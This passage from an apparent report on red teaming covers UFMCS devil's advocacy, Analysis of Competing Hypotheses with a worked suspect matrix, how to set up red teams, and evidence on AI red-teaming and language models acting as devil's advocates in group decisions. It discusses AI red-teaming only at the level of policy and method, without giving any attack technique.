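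Schwenk's meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), found that devil's advocacy, the simpler method, beat ordinary expert advice across the experiments, while dialectical inquiry had no reliable advantage over expert advice. Neither result applies neatly to the handbook, because UFMCS's devil's advocate has to build a case for the opposite position as well as criticise, and the experimenters treated building an opposing case as part of dialectical inquiry.

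The colonel should therefore look for a real dissenter before appointing someone to play the part. The anonymous cards may already show that two or three people prefer mains power, and the colonel could ask them to volunteer as Team B. UFMCS also suggests making people argue against their own view, which may teach them about their assumptions but loses the advantage of sincere dissent.

### Weighing rival explanations

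Sometimes an assumption depends on a disputed explanation of a past event. For example, if someone bombed a checkpoint on the convoy's route last December, whether the road is safe now depends partly on who did it. For questions like this, UFMCS teaches Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA to stop analysts from settling on one explanation and collecting support for it.

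The team lists every plausible explanation and all the evidence, then marks each piece of evidence as consistent with each explanation, inconsistent or neither. Only inconsistency affects the score, at −1 each. The team also rates the credibility and relevance of each item as high (2), medium (1) or low (0), and multiplies the two ratings to get a weight. UFMCS's example has five suspects:

| Evidence | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 | Suspect 4 | Suspect 5 | Weight |
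|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human source: 1, 2, 3 and 5 watched the checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Local news: 3, 4 and 5 disliked movement restrictions | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Phone intercept: 4 and 5 discussed getting detonators | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Unweighted total | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | |
| Weighted total | −6 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | |

Suspects 3 and 4 tie at −1 before weighting. The phone intercept, which is evidence against suspect 3's guilt, has a weight of 4, and the surveillance report, which is evidence against suspect 4's, has a weight of 2. Their totals become −4 and −2, so suspect 4 is the more likely of the two. Suspect 5 leads with or without the weights because no evidence counts against suspect 5's guilt.

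The example also shows a weakness in the method. "Consistent" and "neither" both score 0, so the surveillance and the detonators don't count toward suspect 5's score. A sixth suspect about whom nobody knew anything would also score 0 and tie for first place. In the newspaper row, not having complained in public counts as evidence against being the bomber, though a careful bomber might well keep quiet.

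#### A trial with working analysts

The best test of ACH is a single experiment reported in two papers. The researchers randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, either to learn and use ACH or to work however they liked. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) explain in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* that the analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it.

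Because the researchers supplied all the probabilities, they could calculate the right answer with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The Dengo outnumber the Conda by 45 to 30, but if the clues are independent within each tribe, together they are 2.25 times as likely for a Conda man as for a Dengo man. A man who fits the clues is therefore 1.5 times as likely to be Conda as Dengo, with probabilities of 46% and 31%. Someone who weighed the clues perfectly but ignored tribe size would narrowly choose the Acanda, who make up only 5% of the population.

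Analysts using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) chose the Conda about as often as analysts who worked in their own way (36% compared with 33%). ACH has no step for considering starting probabilities, such as those based on tribe size. Only 3 of the 25 analysts using ACH took tribe size into account, compared with 13 of the 25 others. Most of the ACH group also didn't apply the method as taught, as only five relied solely on inconsistent evidence.

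*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examined the probabilities that the same analysts gave. The ACH group's probabilities were slightly less accurate, though the difference could have been due to chance. ACH made analysts much better at judging which clues were useful, but those in the ACH group who judged the clues well were no more accurate than the rest of the group.

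The task was simpler than real intelligence work, where analysts don't get exact probabilities and sources may lie. Dhami and colleagues reply that ACH should be easier to use on a simple problem. That is plausible but not certain, because a matrix may help most when there is too much evidence to keep in mind, and one experiment with fairly new analysts is not enough to settle the question.

#### The wider dispute

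Chang, Berdini and colleagues (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, extend the criticism to the whole family of techniques. They argue that a method for correcting one bias can push people into the opposite one, such as from overconfidence to underconfidence. Vague steps also add inconsistency, because two analysts may interpret "consistent with the hypothesis" differently. Both points apply to UFMCS's tools, and the premortem is an obvious candidate for overcorrection. Mandel co-wrote this critique and both papers on the experiment, so the three are not independent assessments.

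Reviewers disagree about how good the evidence is. A 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart found analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) effective, but Mandel and colleagues dispute it, pointing to small samples and missing control groups in the earlier studies. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) concluded that the techniques had received little systematic evaluation.

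Defenders often reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Heuer told a National Academies committee in 2009 that the quality of the analysis was a better measure, partly because it is hard to say whether a probability estimate was accurate. That is fair for most intelligence questions, but the researchers in the tribe experiment knew the right probabilities. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson argues that even if the techniques improve accuracy only modestly, they leave a record that others can review and learn from, and that their discipline reduces the risk of catastrophic misjudgement.

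The experiments do not support the claim about catastrophes. The case for keeping a record is stronger, but a record is only useful if it reflects how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the experiment, 9 of the 25 analysts using ACH gave a final answer that did not match their own matrix. A reviewer could at least have spotted the mismatch and asked about it, so a staff that uses ACH should have someone other than the analyst compare the matrix with the conclusion.

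In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) want analysts to combine structured techniques with forecasting methods. One simple statistical correction already looks promising. The analysts in the experiment gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each person's figures to total 100%, which cut the average error by 35%. They then averaged all 50 people's answers, which brought the reduction to 61%. Much of the gain from averaging came from cancelling out extreme guesses, and averaging random numbers reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it did not do for random numbers. Groups of two or three achieved most of the gain from averaging, so the colonel's staff could do the same for the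 five suspects with a few cards and a calculator.

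## Setting up a red team, and its use in AI development and governance

So far, the colonel's staff has questioned its own plan. UFMCS also trained people to serve on a separate red team that questions a staff's plan for it. In 2015, UFMCS described what such a team needs.

### Protection, credibility and tact

A red team needs the organisation's leaders to protect it, which UFMCS called "top cover". UFMCS believed that even a good team could not succeed under dictatorial leaders. Ideally the team works for the commander, though it may work directly for the chief of staff. The Army's *Red Team Overview Brief* (2009) describes the same arrangement. This gives the team access to someone who can act on its findings, but that person may also have written the plan the team has to criticise, and the team has nobody else to turn to if that person loses patience with it.

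Red team members need credibility in the subject they are questioning. UFMCS warned that a team of people the organisation "can afford to give up" is sure to fail. The staff can dismiss a good objection from such a team because of who raised it. A busy colonel will still be tempted to form one, because the best planners already have work to do. UFMCS cared more about curiosity and a habit of reflection than about rank and education, so a sergeant could serve on the team.

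Criticism should be constructive. A team member should concentrate on what matters most, explain the challenge and offer another way to think about the problem. They don't need to have a solution, since the sergeant may know that the plugs don't fit without knowing what to do about it.

UFMCS also wanted the team to work behind the scenes and take no credit, because people find criticism harder to accept from someone who is loud about it. This protects the planners' pride but makes it easy for them to suppress an objection. If the team instead goes straight to the colonel, the staff may start to treat its members as informers. A sensible compromise is for the team to tell the planners first and agree on a date when it will take anything unresolved to the colonel.

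### A separate team or a habit

UFMCS left open whether the team should be permanent, temporary, on call or a single person. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) recommends forming a team for a particular plan. A sponsor sets the question and must be prepared to act on the answer. The ideal size is six, because a team of fewer than four lacks variety and one of more than eight is hard to run. The team should include both experts on the subject and good analysts who are new to it.

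A team of six would be half the size of the colonel's staff. The Ministry recognises that separate teams take time to set up, use people whom overstretched organisations can't spare, and may be too slow for fast-moving events. Its 2021 edition therefore moved away from formal teams towards a "red team mindset", in which everyone uses quick techniques in their daily work. For example, a staff can check its assumptions, or let everyone speak once before anyone speaks twice, with the most senior people speaking last. The Ministry kept formal teams for complex problems that allow more time.

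The mindset takes far fewer resources, but it loses most of the benefit of a red team. According to the Ministry, outsiders have no stake in the plan and don't share the planners' biases. People who question their own plan have neither advantage. They may also neglect the job when they are busy, since nobody is assigned to it. The colonel could use the quick techniques on every plan and ask for an outside team only when a decision would be hard to reverse.

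In *Maximize Your Returns*, Oren (2026) argues that the US Army should put trained red team members in its divisions, brigades and battalions. In September 2024, the Army's records listed 235 red team positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. Oren would make red teaming an extra duty for existing staff, which avoids creating new posts. But an officer who works for the chief planner every day may find it hard to criticize the chief planner's work.

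### Whether Army red teaming has worked

In 2015 UFMCS wrote that its approach had "proven effective" in organisations from brigades to the Joint Staff, but cited no evidence. In an earlier edition, it listed the headquarters that had red teams and then wrote that red teams "have demonstrated value". Commanders' willingness to assign people to red teams is some evidence that they found the teams useful, but not that their plans improved. No published study appears to have compared the plans or operations of staffs with a UFMCS-trained team to those of staffs without one.

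Oren uses interviews and historical cases to argue that red teaming leads to better results. A retired general credits red team analysis with helping the 7th Infantry Division during the invasion of Panama, and Oren also cites the deception that kept German troops near Calais during the Normandy landings. These operations took place in 1989 and 1944, before UFMCS existed, so they cannot be evidence that its training works. Both also succeeded, and a fair test would include operations that failed despite a red team.

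Army officers have also defended red teaming on theoretical grounds. Bell (2010), in *Searching for the Essence of Red Teaming*, a monograph from the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, argues that a staff becomes more creative when the red team's analysis differs from its own. That is plausible, but the red team's analysis may also differ because it is wrong. Bell quotes the Army's 2009 posture statement, which went much further and said that effective red teaming "ensures" that staffs avoid groupthink and tunnel vision.

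The Army has evaluated other courses more carefully. For the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, Straus, Shanley and colleagues (2014) studied a course on adaptable leadership in *Evaluating Innovative Leader Development in the U.S. Army*. Students were extremely satisfied and knew much more about the course's concepts by the end. Graduates also reported applying what they had learned in their jobs, including by asking subordinates for their views. UFMCS would have wanted the same result from its own teaching, but the evidence comes only from the graduates, because the researchers did not survey their subordinates.

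In the full report, *Innovative Leader Development* (2014), Straus and colleagues recommended checking whether people who did well on the course later did well in their jobs. Even that would not show that the course helped, because able officers may do well at both. A better test of red teaming would be to give red teams to a randomly chosen half of the staffs in a training exercise and have judges compare the plans without knowing which staffs had one. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had wanted military schools to research red teaming as well as teach it. The Army set up the teaching but seems never to have developed the research to the same extent.

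### What AI red-teaming took from the Army

AI companies also use the term "red teaming", usually for probing an AI system for harmful or unintended behaviour. UFMCS listed three tasks for a red team: supporting planning, reviewing existing plans and emulating threats. Most AI red-teaming resembles threat emulation, the one task that UFMCS did not teach. Testers behave as an attacker or a careless user might, and developers try to fix the problems this exposes.

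Histories of AI red-teaming usually trace it to the military and cybersecurity. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) follows the term from wargames, in which soldiers played the enemy, to cybersecurity and then to AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early policy report, also took the idea from cybersecurity and military practice, and described a red team as people who attack their own organisation's systems and practices. AI developers could have learned all this without knowing about UFMCS.

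Current AI exercises also look very different from a small team advising a commander. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies manual red-teaming exercises. The participants may be expert red-teamers, specialists in a relevant subject, or crowdworkers, and their number ranges from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000. They may work alone or in teams, and some write prompts while others judge the results.

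At least one paper on AI red teaming, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), credits UFMCS with turning an ad hoc practice into a systematic method. Its source for this is a 2017 interview with Bryce Hoffman, the UFMCS graduate who sells red team training, rather than the handbook. The paper also recommends premortems before model building starts, though that technique is Klein's rather than UFMCS's.

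### Testing the model or the plan

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming has strayed from its original purpose as an exercise in critical thinking and now focuses too narrowly on flaws in models. But their own history of red-teaming begins with Prussian wargames in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Playing the enemy is thus much older than the kind of questioning UFMCS taught. This undermines their claim about the original purpose, so the case for widening AI red-teaming has to depend on what model tests miss.

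Testers who look only for flaws in a model can miss flaws in the plan for releasing it. Suppose a company plans to release a model if testers find no serious flaw in two weeks. More testers might find more flaws, but they would be working within the same plan. A red team running a Key Assumptions Check would ask why two weeks is enough, whether the engineers will have time to fix what the testers find, and whether anyone has the power to delay the launch. If no one does, better testing will not help much.

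Majumdar and colleagues want this kind of questioning at every stage, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. Before any design work, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, who wants the project and why, and what the system must never do. Later it would examine the data, the suppliers, the monitoring and what happens to users when the system shuts down. They concede that this would be hard to coordinate and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI. They report no trial of the scheme.

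A review that tries to cover everything is hard to finish and can easily become superficial. Feffer and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), propose that the organisers of each exercise state what they are testing, the threat they have in mind, the vulnerability they are looking for and how they will judge success. Having to state all this is a good reason to keep exercises narrow. If a company has to define success beforehand, it cannot later present whatever testing it did as reassurance.

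Organizations can be tempted to use red teams for reassurance. Gillespie and colleagues point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) that companies often advertise that red-teamers tested a product before its release, even though people still disagree about what counts as red-teaming. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly warns that a staff that uses a devil's advocate only as a formality may become more confident in a bad plan because the plan seems to have passed a test.

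It is probably best to keep model tests narrow and review the company's plan separately, with equally specific questions. For example, reviewers could ask which assumptions, if false, would make the company delay a release, and what evidence supports each. They could then record who is responsible for each weak assumption and what changed as a result of the review. A regulator would learn more from that record than from a statement that red-teaming had taken place.

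UFMCS's conditions would matter at least as much in a company as in a brigade. Employees on a red team may lose money if they own shares and recommend a delay, and an executive committed to a launch date can ignore them, just as a colonel can ignore a brigade's red team. Outside reviewers have less to lose, but they depend on the company for information and perhaps for their next contract.

### Language models as dissenters

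Researchers have also used language models as devil's advocates. A person told to disagree may argue half-heartedly or worry about becoming unpopular. A model has no career to protect, but that doesn't make its dissent sincere, and sincerity seemed to matter in the experiments with people.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues had 350 people in 120 small groups predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone and then saw the recommendation of a computer program that the researchers had deliberately trained on biased data. In most groups, GPT-3.5 then argued against either the program or the group's majority. It either posted three objections at the start or kept replying throughout the discussion.

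Only the version that kept arguing against the program made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, probably no more than about seven percentage points. It was barely significant (p = 0.047) and was one of several comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. Arguing against the majority, which is closer to what UFMCS taught, had no significant effect. People in the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, so a leader who judged the versions by how people felt might have dropped the best one.

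#### When some members outrank others

Few of these experiments include differences in rank. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The juniors believed the seniors' opinion of them would affect their pay, and their instructions steered them towards a different choice from the seniors'. Each group made one decision without AI and another with it. In 12 groups, the model posted its own counterarguments. In the other 12, the junior could also send it private objections, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know the junior could do this.

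The juniors' satisfaction with the process averaged 4.92 out of 7 when the model gave counterarguments, compared with 3.79 without AI. But when the model could pass on the juniors' objections, their satisfaction fell to 2.92, and their sense that it was safe to disagree fell from 4.25 to 3.17. Some juniors had expected the group to take their views more seriously if the AI presented them, but then saw the seniors dismiss them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." About 80% of all the groups' decisions followed the seniors' preference.

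The exact figures are uncertain because each version had only 12 juniors, but the result suggests why index cards may work better. Everyone knows that a colleague wrote the card, but not which one. Lee and colleagues' system made a colleague's objection look like a machine's, which gave the seniors an excuse to ignore it.

#### When each member knows something different

Two larger experiments divided the facts among a group's members, as Stasser and Titus had done. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), Alsobay and colleagues asked 1,475 people in 281 groups to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, some had a human facilitator, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, and others had no help. GPT-4o got groups to share more information, but neither it nor the human facilitator significantly improved their decisions.

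Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a better result with GPT-5. They asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. In a third of the groups the model wrote to everyone, in another third it wrote to each member privately, and the rest had no help. The model followed the discussion without knowing which candidate was best, and chose when to summarise, encourage a quiet member or argue for an alternative. In each of these two conditions, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) chose correctly, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without help.

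This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the devil's advocacy helped, because the same groups also got summaries and encouragement. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may come from persuading a last holdout. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed more of the best candidate's hidden strengths than groups without help. Groups whose members got private messages did not reveal significantly more, yet they did just as well as those with a shared facilitator.

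The task was also a weak test of a cure for groupthink. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the groups did not start out agreeing on the wrong one, unlike the colonel's staff, who agreed on the wrong answer about the radios. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that research on AI devil's advocates has concentrated on tasks whose answers researchers can check. Nobody can check a plan for moving a headquarters or safely releasing an AI model that way before carrying it out.

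The colonel can still try a language model with little risk, as long as everyone writes down their own objections before seeing the model's. Otherwise all twelve people may start from the same list. Anyone who finds one of the model's objections convincing should check it and argue for it themselves, since the group may ignore an objection that comes only from an AI.
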